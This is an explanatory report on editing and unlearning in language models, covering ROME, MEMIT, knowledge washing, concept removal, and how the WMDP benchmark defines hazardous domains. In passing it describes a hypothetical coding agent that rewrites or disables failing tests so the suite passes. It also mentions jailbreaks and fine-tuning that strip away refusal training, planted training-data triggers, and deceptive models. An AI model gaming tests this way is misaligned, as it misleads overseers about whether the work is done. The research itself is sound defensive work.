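# Removing whole domains of knowledge and changing goals in language models

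## Facts, skills, domains and goals as targets of an edit

Model editing changes what a trained language model says or does by making a targeted change to its weights, the numbers learned in training, without retraining it from scratch. Much of the early work dealt with single facts. For example, a GPT model completes the sentence "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Seattle". *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which rewrites one matrix inside such a model so that it answers "Paris".

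Researchers have since turned to much larger targets, such as everything a model knows about virology, its ability to write code, its habit of flattering people, and the goals it acts on. It isn't clear that editing more individual facts would change any of these, mostly because nobody can list in advance every output that should change. Understanding the alternatives requires a rough picture of the network.

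### The parts of a transformer

Most language models are transformers that predict text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The model turns each input token into a vector, a list of numbers, and every layer then adds its result to the vector at each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

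Each layer contains an attention block followed by a feed-forward block. If $x$ is the state of the stream at one position, then, leaving out a rescaling step in front of each block, the layer computes

$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \text{Attn}(x \text{ and the earlier positions}), \qquad x_{\text{new}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{FFN}(x_{\text{mid}}).$$

After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and a normalising function turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

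Attention moves information between positions. Each attention block has several heads that run in parallel. Each head computes a weight for every position up to the current one, then adds a transformed piece of those positions' streams to the current stream. For the sentence about the Space Needle, Meng and colleagues propose that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers recall properties of the building at the last token of its name, and that attention in higher layers carries this information to the end of the sentence, where the model uses it.

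The feed-forward block works on each position separately. It is made of hidden units, the feed-forward neurons, and each neuron $u$ has an input vector $w_{\text{in},u}$ and an output vector $w_{\text{out},u}$. The block computes

$$n_u = g(x_{\text{mid}} \cdot w_{\text{in},u}), \qquad \text{FFN}(x_{\text{mid}}) = \sum_u n_u\, w_{\text{out},u},$$

where $g$ is a nonlinear function, for instance one that replaces negative numbers with zero. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), the input vector acts as a pattern detector, and the output vector is what goes into the stream when the pattern is there. The number $n_u$ sets how much of it goes in.

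The vectors $w_{\text{in},u}$ and $w_{\text{out},u}$ are weights, which stay the same whatever text the model receives. The number $n_u$ is an activation, which the model computes afresh for every token. In this report, an edit changes weights and so affects all later use of the model, whereas overwriting an activation during one run leaves the model as it was. Setting either $n_u$ or $w_{\text{out},u}$ to zero removes the term $n_u w_{\text{out},u}$ from the sum, but only the change to $w_{\text{out},u}$ is permanent.

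Ablation means setting parts of a network to zero, or deleting them, to remove what they do. It is used both as an experiment, to see what breaks without a given neuron, and as a method of editing. *Weight Patching* (2026) takes attention heads and single feed-forward neurons as the basic units for interventions on both activations and weights. Ferrando and colleagues caution that setting activations to zero can push the network into states unlike any that occur in normal use, so that the damage partly results from the unusual state. Some experimenters therefore use the neuron's average activation instead of zero.

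Crowding and redundancy make it hard to remove anything from a model with this design. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) points out that every component adds to the same stream, and that what it adds stays available to all later layers. But a single feed-forward block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that by the middle of a 50-layer model, the neurons that have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by a hundred to one, so their outputs must overlap. According to *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* (2026), that overlap complicates tracing a behaviour to individual neurons. Models are also redundant. They can lose a good share of their attention heads with little loss of performance, and Ferrando and colleagues report cases in which later components compensate after an experimenter disables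 an earlier one. An ability may therefore survive a small edit, and a larger edit will probably affect something else as well.

### Four kinds of target

A fact is the easiest target to specify. Meng and colleagues write it as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Space Needle, is located in, Seattle). A fact edit replaces the object. The editor knows which answer the model should give before and after the edit, and can test the edit with the original sentence, paraphrases of it, and statements about other things that should stay the same.

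The case for treating skills, such as writing Python, as a separate category comes from an exchange on the forum LessWrong. In his 2023 post *Deep Forgetting & Unlearning for Safely-Scoped LLMs*, the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper divided what one might want to remove from a model into facts, such as the ingredients of a weapon, and tendencies, such as dishonesty. Thomas Kwa replied that this left out what he called "deep knowledge" or "algorithms for doing things". He wrote that GPT-4's knowledge of coding, like his own, does not reduce to a list of facts, yet it seems possible to remove it. Casper agreed and added skills to the post as a third class, crediting Kwa.

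Programming illustrates Kwa's point. A triple can encode the fact that Python's `len` function returns the number of items in a list, but no triple holds the answer to why a newly written loop skips the last row of a table. The model has to work through the loop to find out. People could write endlessly many loops, so an editor could not list them all, and it is not clear what the replacement object would be if she did.

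*The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM* argues against drawing so firm a line between facts and skills. Writing Python requires knowledge of its syntax, and writing recursive functions (functions that call themselves) requires knowledge of certain patterns, and both kinds of knowledge could be removed much as facts are. This seems right, since a model that lost the syntax would lose the skill, even though the skill takes more than such knowledge. But the argument holds only if the model can't work out the missing knowledge again, and the post claims this only for the models of its time, especially when they have no room to write out intermediate steps. A stronger model that reasons at length before it answers may be able to work it out.

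A domain is a coherent body of knowledge and skill, such as virology. Virology includes facts that fit into triples, such as which receptor a virus binds to, and skills, such as finding out why a cell culture failed. Much of it belongs just as much to immunology or cell biology. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, distinguish knowledge, which they take to be typically localised, from capabilities, which arise when many pieces of knowledge interact and are therefore spread more widely through the weights. They rank removal by difficulty accordingly, and virology includes targets of every kind they list. The effect of particular training examples is the easiest to remove, and general knowledge that many documents share is harder. The hardest targets are knowledge whose danger depends on who is asking, and abilities that combine several basic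 competences and that nobody can trace to particular examples.

Goals and dispositions, by contrast, concern what a model does with its knowledge. A goal here means an outcome that a system's behaviour is organised to bring about across different situations. Suppose a coding agent faces a series of failing test suites. It repairs the program in one case, rewrites the tests in another, and switches the tests off in a third. Each time the suite passes, whether or not the program works, so it would be reasonable to call passing tests the agent's goal. A disposition is a weaker notion. It is a stable tendency, such as praising whatever work a user submits, and one can establish that a model has it without deciding whether it serves a goal.

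Removing knowledge is a poor way to change a model's values or goals. Barez and colleagues argue that values emerge from a model's broader knowledge and capabilities, so targeted removal alone cannot reliably alter them. The LessWrong post *How model editing could help with the alignment problem* similarly argues that a goal remains after the facts it draws on are erased.

### Why people want the larger edits

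The most obvious motive is to prevent misuse. A model that can explain how to grow a pathogen can explain it to anyone, so developers train their models to refuse. In his post, Casper gathered evidence that this training is shallow. Prompts worded to get around it, known as jailbreaks, can succeed, and in one study he cites, fine-tuning (further training on a small dataset) undid it with as few as ten examples. He compares fine-tuning to a thin wrapper around mechanisms that the original training built. Models whose weights anyone can download are even more exposed because, as O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) note in *Deep Ignorance*, an attacker can alter the weights or activations directly. If the ability itself were removed, a jailbreak could not elicit it.

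Casper's argument also covers failures other than misuse. He holds that a model in a high-stakes setting should have only the knowledge its intended application requires. Developers cannot provoke, or even imagine, some failures before release, such as a hidden trigger planted in the training data or deliberate deception by the model, so they cannot rely on tests to catch them. A model that lacks abilities outside its job has fewer ways to fail, including ways nobody predicted. Casper uses the term "scoping" for limiting a model to its purpose. Scoping can be passive, where the model keeps only what the job needs, as with a whitelist, or active, where developers remove particular unwanted things, as with a blacklist. Removing a domain is active scoping. Kwa's comment extended the blacklist beyond subjects like biology to a model's abilities to improve itself, to escape, and to alter itself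 in ways that change its final goals.

Removing knowledge has drawbacks, some of which readers raised in the comments under the same post. One objected that a model trained only on harmless information would be like a rabbit among predators, unable to protect itself. Another wanted models to lose the tendency to manipulate but still understand what manipulation is. Barez and colleagues raise a more technical concern, that a model stripped of detailed knowledge of security vulnerabilities may no longer recognise and avoid them in new contexts. Casper accepts that many systems will need broad abilities. His argument is strongest for a model with a narrow job. For a general assistant, which is meant to help with nearly everything, it mostly supports removing a short list of dangerous subjects, and even then the effect on neighbouring subjects matters.

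In 2023, Nicky Pochinkov tested whether a language model's abilities are separable by trying to delete the parts of several models that served coding while keeping the rest. He hoped that if some part of a network were dedicated to having a goal, one might be able to replace that part without changing anything else. He said he had not found such a part.

*How model editing could help with the alignment problem* argued that existing fact editors were aimed at the wrong targets for alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. The post called for methods that could eventually edit goals. In the nearer term, it suggested modifying a model's decisions through its written reasoning, editing its understanding of a larger system such as the rules of a programming language, and working on a whole domain such as mycology, the study of fungi. The post included no experiments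 on these proposals, but Pochinkov reported measurements for one ability.

### The vocabulary of removal and the order of the work

Work on removing domains takes most of its terms from machine unlearning, the study of how to make a trained model lose chosen knowledge or abilities and keep the rest. That field developed largely around privacy, where the task is to undo the influence of particular records. In a 2023 competition, for example, entrants had to make an age-guessing model forget certain face photographs. A commenter under Casper's post explained why this approach does not transfer easily to dangerous knowledge. If such knowledge came from identifiable documents, developers could leave those documents out of training. The harder case is knowledge that a model assembles from many individually harmless sources, such as ordinary biology textbooks.

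Unlearning a domain usually requires two datasets. The forget set contains examples of what the model should lose, such as papers and exam questions on virology, and the retain set contains examples of what it should keep. Under Barez and colleagues' definition, the changed model should no longer exhibit or retain the knowledge demonstrated in the forget set, while its performance on unrelated tasks stays the same. Collateral damage is the loss of any knowledge or ability that the model was meant to keep.

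*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* describes how the forget and retain sets differ for factual knowledge. An evaluator can test forgetting by trying many phrasings of the same facts, but to test retention she has to consider every fact outside the target, a far larger collection that nobody has written down. In practice, the retain set therefore determines where the removal stops. If it contains no immunology, a procedure that destroys the model's knowledge of immunology along with virology is not penalized, and the person running it may never notice.

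Barez and colleagues name three things that effective unlearning depends on: accurate identification of the target, removal that nobody can reverse, and thorough evaluation. With the choice of timing added, the work runs in this order:

1. Mark out the target. For a domain this means deciding where it ends and choosing the forget and retain sets. For a goal or a disposition it means saying which behaviour, in which situations, would count as evidence of it.
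2. Choose when to intervene. Developers can filter the domain out of the training data, as O'Brien and colleagues did. They can arrange training so that the domain collects in parameters they can later delete, or they can wait and change the finished model. Filtering is not model editing in the strict sense, but it competes for the same job. Someone who has only downloaded a finished model has no choice at this step.
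3. Remove the target, by ablation, by further training or by deleting the parameters set aside for it. A goal calls for replacement more often than removal, since a model with no goals at all is seldom what anyone wants.
4. Test the result, both for what should have gone and for what should have stayed.

A low score on virology questions is weak evidence that an edit has removed the knowledge, because a model can fail a question in one wording and answer it in another, or answer it after a little more training. Evaluators therefore use a relearning test, in which they train the edited model further, often on a small amount of data, and measure how fast the knowledge returns. If the model relearns virology much faster than a model that never learned it could, much of the knowledge was probably still in the weights.

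## Why editing fact by fact does not remove a domain

ROME can change what a model says about one virus. A developer who tried to remove virology by editing every fact in this way would damage the model's other knowledge and still leave much of virology in place. The arithmetic behind ROME helps explain why, and it is simple enough to follow by hand.

### How ROME rewrites a fact

Meng and colleagues first look for the part of the network that recalls the fact. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the clean run the model predicts "Seattle", and the experimenter records all the activations. In the corrupted run she adds random noise to the vectors for the tokens of "The Space Needle", and the probability of "Seattle" falls. She then repeats the corrupted run, but at one token and one layer she puts back the state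 from the clean run. If the probability of "Seattle" rises again, that state carries information the model needs for its answer. The size of the rise is the state's indirect effect,

$$\text{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o),$$

where $o$ is the correct object.

Meng and colleagues tried this with 1,000 factual statements on GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only a feed-forward block's contribution at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. The researchers based their account of how the middle layers recall facts on these results.

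To make an edit, ROME treats part of one feed-forward block as a store of keys and values. The key is a vector $k$ containing the activations $n_u$ of all the block's neurons at one token. The value is the block's output, $Wk$, where the columns of the matrix $W$ are the neurons' output vectors $w_{\text{out},u}$. At the last token of "Space Needle", the key identifies the building, and the value contains the information the layer adds about it, including its location.

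The edit has three steps:

1. Find the key $k_*$ for the subject. ROME runs the model on the subject's name after 50 random snippets of text, each 2 to 10 tokens long, and averages the keys at the name's last token.
2. Find a value $v_*$ that produces the new answer. ROME searches for a vector that makes the model predict "Paris" when it replaces the block's output at that token. A penalty keeps the model's predictions for "Space Needle is a" close to what they were, so that the Space Needle doesn't turn into something other than a tower.
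3. Change the matrix so that $k_*$ produces $v_*$.

The last step uses the formula

$$W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}k_*}.$$

Here $W'$ is the edited matrix, and $v_* - Wk_*$ is the difference between the value the editor wants and the layer's current value. The matrix $C = KK^T$ summarises the keys already in use, which are the columns of $K$. Nobody has a list of those keys, so Meng and colleagues estimate $C$ from a sample of Wikipedia. The superscript $T$ turns a column of numbers into a row, and a column times a row is a matrix. The denominator of $\Lambda$ is a single number that scales the change so that $W'k_*$ equals $v_*$. Of all the matrices that meet this condition, $W'$ gives the smallest total squared error on the old keys.

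The method is called "rank-one" because, whatever the input, the edit adds some multiple of the same vector $\Lambda$. For any other key $k$, the output changes by

$$W'k - Wk = (v_* - Wk_*)\;\frac{k_*^{T}C^{-1}k}{k_*^{T}C^{-1}k_*}.$$

The fraction measures how similar $k$ is to the edited key $k_*$, with $C^{-1}$ giving less weight to directions that many ordinary keys share. It equals 1 for $k_*$ and 0 for a key that has nothing in common with $k_*$. A key for a related subject usually has something in common with $k_*$, so the edit changes the output for that key too.

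### A worked example in two dimensions

A layer with two neurons and a two-dimensional stream is enough to show the effect. Let $W$ and $C$ both be the identity matrix, which returns every vector unchanged. The editor wants the key $k_* = (1, 0)$ to produce $v_* = (0, 1)$. The gap is $(0,1) - (1,0) = (-1, 1)$ and the denominator is 1, so

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}-1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

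| Key | Output before the edit | Output after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited key | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1), an unrelated key | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8), a similar key | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) |

If (1, 0) stands for one virus and (0.6, 0.8) for a related one, an edit intended only for the first also applies 60% of its change to the model's knowledge of the second.

She might notice this and make another edit to restore the old output for (0.6, 0.8). The formula does that exactly, but the edit also changes the outputs for other keys. The key (1, 0) now gives (0.36, 0.64) instead of the (0, 1) she had asked for, and the key (0, 1), which the first edit did not change, now gives (0.48, 0.52).

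Suppose instead that she sets new outputs for both (1, 0) and (0, 1). Every other key is a combination of these two, so its output is the same combination of the two new outputs, and nothing remains of the original matrix. In a real model such as Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, each layer has 14,336 feed-forward neurons, so it would take that many edits with independent keys to determine one of its matrices completely. But as the example shows, damage begins well before that many edits, with the first key that is similar to an edited one.

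A single ROME edit has little effect on other facts. Meng and colleagues tested the method on 7,500 false statements, such as that Pierre Curie's field was medicine. After each edit, GPT-2 XL almost always gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one, and it did so for 96.4% of paraphrases. In prompts about other subjects for which the old answer was true, that answer was still more probable than the new one 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before the edit. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same statements lowered that figure to 40.4%. A drop of 2.7 points is small for one edit, but removing a domain would require thousands of edits to the same model.

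### From one fact to thousands

MEMIT, the successor to ROME, makes thousands of edits together. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, put the keys of all the new facts into a matrix $K_1$ and the values they should produce into a matrix $M_1$. The change to a layer's matrix $W_0$ is

$$\Delta = R\,K_1^{T}\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^{T})^{-1}, \qquad R = M_1 - W_0K_1, \qquad C_0 = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[kk^{T}].$$

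$R$ contains the gaps for all the facts, and $\mathbb{E}[kk^T]$ is an average over keys from ordinary text. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) explains that $\lambda$ sets how strongly the layer retains its old associations relative to the new ones. A typical value is 15,000.

MEMIT minimises the total error over old and new facts together, so unlike ROME it does not force any single edit to be exact. If $C_0$ is the identity, MEMIT's edit in the two-dimensional example moves the output for (1, 0) only halfway, to (0.5, 0.5). The similar key then gives (0.3, 1.1), which is closer to its old output than ROME's (0, 1.4).

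If MEMIT edited a single layer and that layer moved the model's state only halfway to its target, the fact would be only half edited, so MEMIT spreads the change across several layers. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, it edits layers 3 to 8, which were chosen using causal tracing. For each fact, MEMIT first finds the state at layer 8 that would make the model give the new answer. Layer 3 then supplies a sixth of the difference between the current state and that target, layer 4 supplies a fifth of what is left, and so on until layer 8 supplies the remainder. MEMIT recomputes the activations after editing each layer, because each edit changes the input to all later layers.

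Meng and colleagues compared MEMIT with ROME, which they ran 10,000 times in a row on one copy of GPT-J. The results below are percentages of prompts.

| Model | New answer ahead of the true one | Same, for paraphrases | True answer ahead for nearby subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, unedited | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 |
| 10,000 edits with ROME | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
| 10,000 edits with MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |

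ROME worked well up to 10 edits and began to degrade at 32. By 10,000 edits, its results were close to chance. MEMIT degrades much less, although it still lowers scores on nearby subjects by about 10 points.

The evidence is mixed on whether editing a domain would work less well than editing this random collection of facts because the domain's subjects resemble each other. The MEMIT experiments also combined facts from two relations, with either similar or different kinds of subjects, and edited up to 700 at a time. The results stayed close to the average for the two relations edited separately. The variety of subjects made little difference at that size, but 700 facts would be a small part of a domain like virology.

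Editors who kept finding facts they had missed would have to apply MEMIT repeatedly, which causes a further problem. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, made long sequences of edits with both ROME and MEMIT. The models gradually lost earlier edits and got worse at other tasks, then broke down abruptly. We would expect this kind of failure from the two-dimensional example, because each new edit also changes the outputs for keys that earlier edits had set.

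### What a list of facts leaves out

Even an editor that never degraded would need a list of the facts to remove. People have entered some of virology into databases as triples, but there is no list of what a model has learned from papers, lecture notes and forum posts.

The list's format is also too narrow. MEMIT edits facts written as triples of subject, relation, and object, which Meng and colleagues state do not cover procedural knowledge, mathematical knowledge, or spatial and temporal reasoning. The format therefore leaves out skills such as working out why a cell culture failed.

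The format also works in only one direction. Meng and colleagues note that ROME treats "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" as separate associations, each of which needs its own edit. The key comes from the subject's name, so a prompt that never mentions the name produces a different key and may get the old answer. After an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, for example, GPT-2 can still answer as it did before the edit when the prompt leaves out the tower's name. Somebody looking for dangerous information could easily describe a virus without naming it, and might get the unedited answer in the same way. The way a tokenizer splits a name can matter too, because ROME reads the key at the name's last token.

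Editing a fact also often fails to change what follows from it. If an editor changes which receptor a virus binds to, the model's answers about which cells the virus can enter and which drugs might block it should change too. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) call these changes "ripple effects" in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, and found that editors often fail to produce them. *MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tests the same weakness with questions that chain facts together. For instance, if an edit changes who the British prime minister is, the model should name a different person as the prime minister's spouse. Edited models usually recalled the new fact but did very badly on the chained questions.

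When the goal is removal, this weakness leaves a way to recover the deleted fact. If an edit stops the model from naming the receptor but leaves the facts about which cells the virus enters and which drugs block it, a user can probably infer the receptor, and perhaps the model can too. The editor would also have to remove these related facts, then the facts related to those, and would eventually reach facts that belong to ordinary cell biology.

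Edits can also cause unintended changes. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine in GPT-2 XL, the model described him as the inventor of the first vaccine. Meng and colleagues warn that an edited model will generate plausible new claims with no basis in evidence. Thousands of edits to a model's knowledge of virology might therefore make it give confident, wrong answers about diseases, which could endanger someone asking an innocent question.

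### Locating a fact and editing it

If causal tracing showed where a model stores a domain, an editor could change those weights directly instead of listing every fact. Early evidence from GPT-2 XL was encouraging. ROME's edits carried over to paraphrases best at layer 18, in the middle range where tracing had found strong effects on average. Edits at other tokens or in distant layers worked less well.

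In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found almost no connection between where tracing locates an individual fact and where editing it works best. Tracing might point to one layer, but an edit in a different layer could succeed just as well or better. Knowing which layers were generally good for editing was more useful than knowing where tracing had located the fact.

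The two findings are compatible because the earlier one concerned averages over many facts. An edit can succeed in a layer that doesn't hold the fact because every layer adds to the same stream, so a large enough addition at one layer can outweigh what the others contribute. The old information may still be in the weights, which is a serious problem for removal but hardly matters to someone correcting an outdated fact, as long as the new answer comes out. The usual measure of success makes this hard to notice, because an edit passes if the new object is more probable than the old one, even when the old one is almost as probable.

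### Attempts to stretch direct editing

Several groups have tried to use editing to remove knowledge. In the largest attempt, *Large Scale Knowledge Washing*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) converted triples from Wikipedia into 332,036 factual sentences. They found that GPT-J could complete 40,182 of them correctly and tried to make it fail on those.

MEMIT can do this after a fashion, if the editor replaces each object with the marker that ends a text. Wang and colleagues object that it adds new associations to a model with finite capacity when the aim is to take old ones away. Their own method, LAW, looks for a change $\Delta$ that disrupts the outputs for the unwanted keys $K_w$ as much as possible while it limits the disruption to keys in general:

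$$\max_{\Delta}\ \|\Delta K_w\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{\|\Delta K\|^2}{\|K\|^2} \le \beta.$$

The double bars denote the overall size of a matrix, and $\beta$ sets how much disruption the edit may cause. In practice, LAW still depends on MEMIT's solution as a starting point. When Wang and colleagues started from random numbers instead in a smaller test, GPT-2 XL kept 88% of the target facts.

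After LAW, GPT-J could still complete 13.85% of the 40,182 facts (about 5,600), compared with 25.36% after MEMIT. The model's average accuracy on tests of language understanding and reasoning fell only slightly, from 65.6% to 63.9% after LAW and 64.4% after MEMIT. Training that reversed the normal objective removed every fact, but it also reduced that accuracy to about 17%.

LAW did better on shorter lists. GPT-J retained none of the 1,951 facts from one dataset and 3% of the 5,702 facts from another. The datasets differ in more than length, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the other evidence that editing gets harder as the list grows. A larger $\beta$ removes more facts but also lowers accuracy on the general tests. In one series of tests on GPT-2 XL, raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the surviving facts from 43% to 2% and general accuracy from 51% to 39%.

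These results are impressive for a list of 40,000 facts, but they don't carry over easily to a domain, because Wang and colleagues set out to remove facts while preserving the model's ability to reason. Someone removing virology also wants to remove the part of that ability used to find faults in virology experiments. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs triples and that removing knowledge from plain text might be harder. They also counted a fact as known only if the answer appeared in the model's next ten tokens, so the 86% not counted as known could include facts that the model still stored but didn't output within that limit.

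*Targeted Angular Reversal of Weights (TARS) for Knowledge Removal* (Davies, Iacovides and Mandic, 2024) targets a whole concept rather than a single fact triple. TARS starts with a long description of the concept that ends "This is a description of". If the text describes a detective with a deerstalker hat and a friend called Watson, the model's state at the final token should represent Sherlock Holmes. To refine this representation, TARS adds random noise to it many times, keeps the versions that give "Sherlock" a probability of at least 95%, and averages them.

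TARS then compares this vector with the input vectors of the feed-forward neurons. Llama 3.1 8B has 917,504 such vectors, two per neuron. TARS replaces the closest matches with the reversed concept vector, so the concept now tends to suppress those neurons' activity.

One replacement was enough to lower the probability of "Sherlock" after a description of him from 0.41 to 0.00. Four replacements lowered Saturn from 0.77 to 0.00, and three lowered Voldemort from 0.19 to 0.00. The removal also worked from name to description, where ROME fails. When the prompt named Sherlock Holmes, the edited model called him a high quality game. An edit aimed at the English word "dog" also suppressed "chien" in French and "Hund" in German.

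Davies and colleagues measured side effects by comparing the model's predictions before and after they removed five concepts, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical. The median divergence was 0.0015 on general Wikipedia text. On pages about the five concepts, it ranged from 0.09 for dogs to 0.89 for Sherlock Holmes, so the edits mostly changed predictions about the concepts they targeted.

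TARS comes closer to removing a domain than editing any list of triples does, but all five of its targets have a name that the model can produce as its next word. The method relies on this to find the concept vector, and Davies and colleagues rely on it to measure success. A model can help with a virology experiment without "virology" ever being a likely next word. TARS could be run on hundreds of viruses and techniques in turn, but someone would again have to list everything to be removed. Tests on five concepts also provide little evidence about how removing several hundred related ones would affect the model's knowledge of the rest of biology.

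AlphaEdit (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tries to protect knowledge that should stay by restricting each weight change $\Delta$ to directions that the keys of that knowledge don't use. This makes $\Delta K_0$ approximately zero, where $K_0$ holds those keys. In the two-dimensional example, protecting (0, 1) still allows edits along (1, 0), but protecting (0.6, 0.8) as well rules out any edit, because the two keys span the plane. There is usually room to edit facts unrelated to the protected ones. But virology overlaps with immunology, and if their keys overlap in the same way, protecting immunology would also shield part of virology from removal.

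Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ZeroUnlearn*, apply a similar idea to a layer's outputs. Their method redirects each unwanted fact to a neutral value, such as the marker that ends a text, and also removes the direction of the old value from everything the layer produces. If the old values of the $n$ unwanted facts form the columns of $M_f$, the method multiplies the layer's matrix by a projection $P$ that deletes all the directions in $M_f$. With $d$ dimensions in the stream,

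$$\text{rank}(P) = d - \text{rank}(M_f) \ge d - n.$$

The rank is the number of independent directions that the layer can still write in. Forgetting 10 facts in a model with 4,096 dimensions, such as Llama 3.1 8B, removes at most 10 of these directions. Forgetting 4,096 facts with independent values would remove all of them. Lin and colleagues therefore present the method as a tool for small numbers of facts and offer a separate gradient descent version for larger batches. They report that both versions make models forget facts more effectively than earlier editors do.

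### Where fact editing does work

Defenders of fact editing can fairly reply that much of this criticism faults the tools for failing at something they were never meant to do. Meng and colleagues built ROME to study how models store knowledge and say it isn't a practical method for large-scale changes. Fact editors do well when the facts to be removed can be listed. A company that has to remove the home addresses of fifty people, for example, knows which facts to remove and can test each one. LAW removed nearly 2,000 facts from GPT-J, and its test detected none of them afterward.

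*Editing as Unlearning* (2025) supports this reply. It compared ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit and other editors with methods designed for unlearning. Some editors, including AlphaEdit, performed well against those methods, especially on knowledge from the model's original training. Researchers have also adapted fact editors to reduce toxicity and bias.

Fact-by-fact editing becomes harder to justify as the target becomes harder to list. A developer who wants to remove fifty addresses can list them all, and is finished once each entry has been edited. Any list of virology facts is only a sample of the domain, so a good score on it is little evidence of how the model will handle questions nobody thought to include. Removing virology therefore requires a method that can generalise from examples. RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), for instance, trains the model to scramble its internal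 states when it processes text from the forget set. Developers still have to choose that text, but they don't have to break it down into facts.

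## Deciding what counts as the domain

Before removing bioengineering from a model, a developer has to define the domain with two datasets, a forget set and a retain set. Many texts don't clearly belong in either. For example, a paper on gene therapy may explain how to engineer a virus that carries genes into cells, which is useful in medicine and possibly also hazardous.

### A definition of the forget set

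Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Domains to Instances*, define the forget set for a whole domain. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the training corpus and let $\phi$ be a domain indicator, a function that assigns each text $x$ to one domain. For a domain $q$, the real forget set contains every training text that $\phi$ assigns to $q$:

$$\mathcal{D}_f^{\text{real}} = \{x \in \mathcal{D} \mid \phi(x) = q\}.$$

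The ideal forget set adds every text outside the corpus that carries the same information as one of these, such as a paraphrase or a logical consequence. With $\sim$ for this kind of equivalence,

$$\mathcal{D}_f^{\text{ideal}} = \mathcal{D}_f^{\text{real}} \cup \{x' \notin \mathcal{D} \mid \exists\, x \in \mathcal{D}_f^{\text{real}},\ x' \sim x\}.$$

Forgetting a domain requires someone to supply an indicator $\phi$ first, which takes most of the effort. Forgetting a single statement doesn't require one. If the statement is "Ron is 16 years old", the real set contains the copies of that sentence in the corpus, and the ideal set also contains its rewordings. Anyone can check whether a given sentence belongs to either set.

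The definition also fits some subjects better than others, because $\phi$ gives each text a single domain. A chapter on how viruses enter cells, for example, has to go to either virology or cell biology. A text outside the corpus enters the ideal set only if it is equivalent to a single text in the real set, so the definition doesn't cover something the model could work out by combining five texts from other domains.

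In practice, nobody can write down the ideal set, and people outside the company that trained a model rarely have its corpus, so they work with a sample of the domain.

### How WMDP marks out a hazardous domain

Researchers often take their sample of hazardous knowledge from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li, Pan and colleagues published in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). It has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions, of which 1,273 are on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry.

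Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, at a cost of more than $200,000. They began with threat models, which describe the stages of an attack, and asked what an attacker would need to know at each stage. For a cyberattack, the stages are gathering information about the target, finding a weakness and building a tool to exploit it, using the tool, and keeping control of the machine. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question.

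Li and colleagues distinguish three levels of hazard. General knowledge, such as what mitochondria do, should stay in the model. Instructions for making a weapon should be removed, but WMDP excludes them because publishing such questions with their answers would help the people the benchmark is meant to stop. WMDP tests the level between these, which includes expert virology. Its questions cover knowledge that is a precursor, a neighbour or a component of the real hazard. For instance, a cyberweapon needs a payload, a trigger and a way to spread, so WMDP includes questions about components of this kind that have mainly offensive uses. It mostly excludes defensive knowledge, such as biosafety protocols, so that unlearning would not take it away from people with good reasons to use it.

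This only works if removing the nearby knowledge also removes the hazard. Li and colleagues partly tested this with 122 biology questions they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, scored about the same on the withheld questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning with RMU. That is decent evidence for the proxy, although the withheld questions came from the same process and were also multiple-choice. Neither set measures whether a model could help someone through the long series of steps needed to build a weapon.

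The forget set for biology consists of biomedical papers from PubMed that Li and colleagues had used to write the questions. For cybersecurity, it consists of relevant passages from documents on GitHub. They didn't try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the harm to the model's other abilities. RMU never trains on the questions themselves, so it has to generalise, but only from the papers to the questions based on them.

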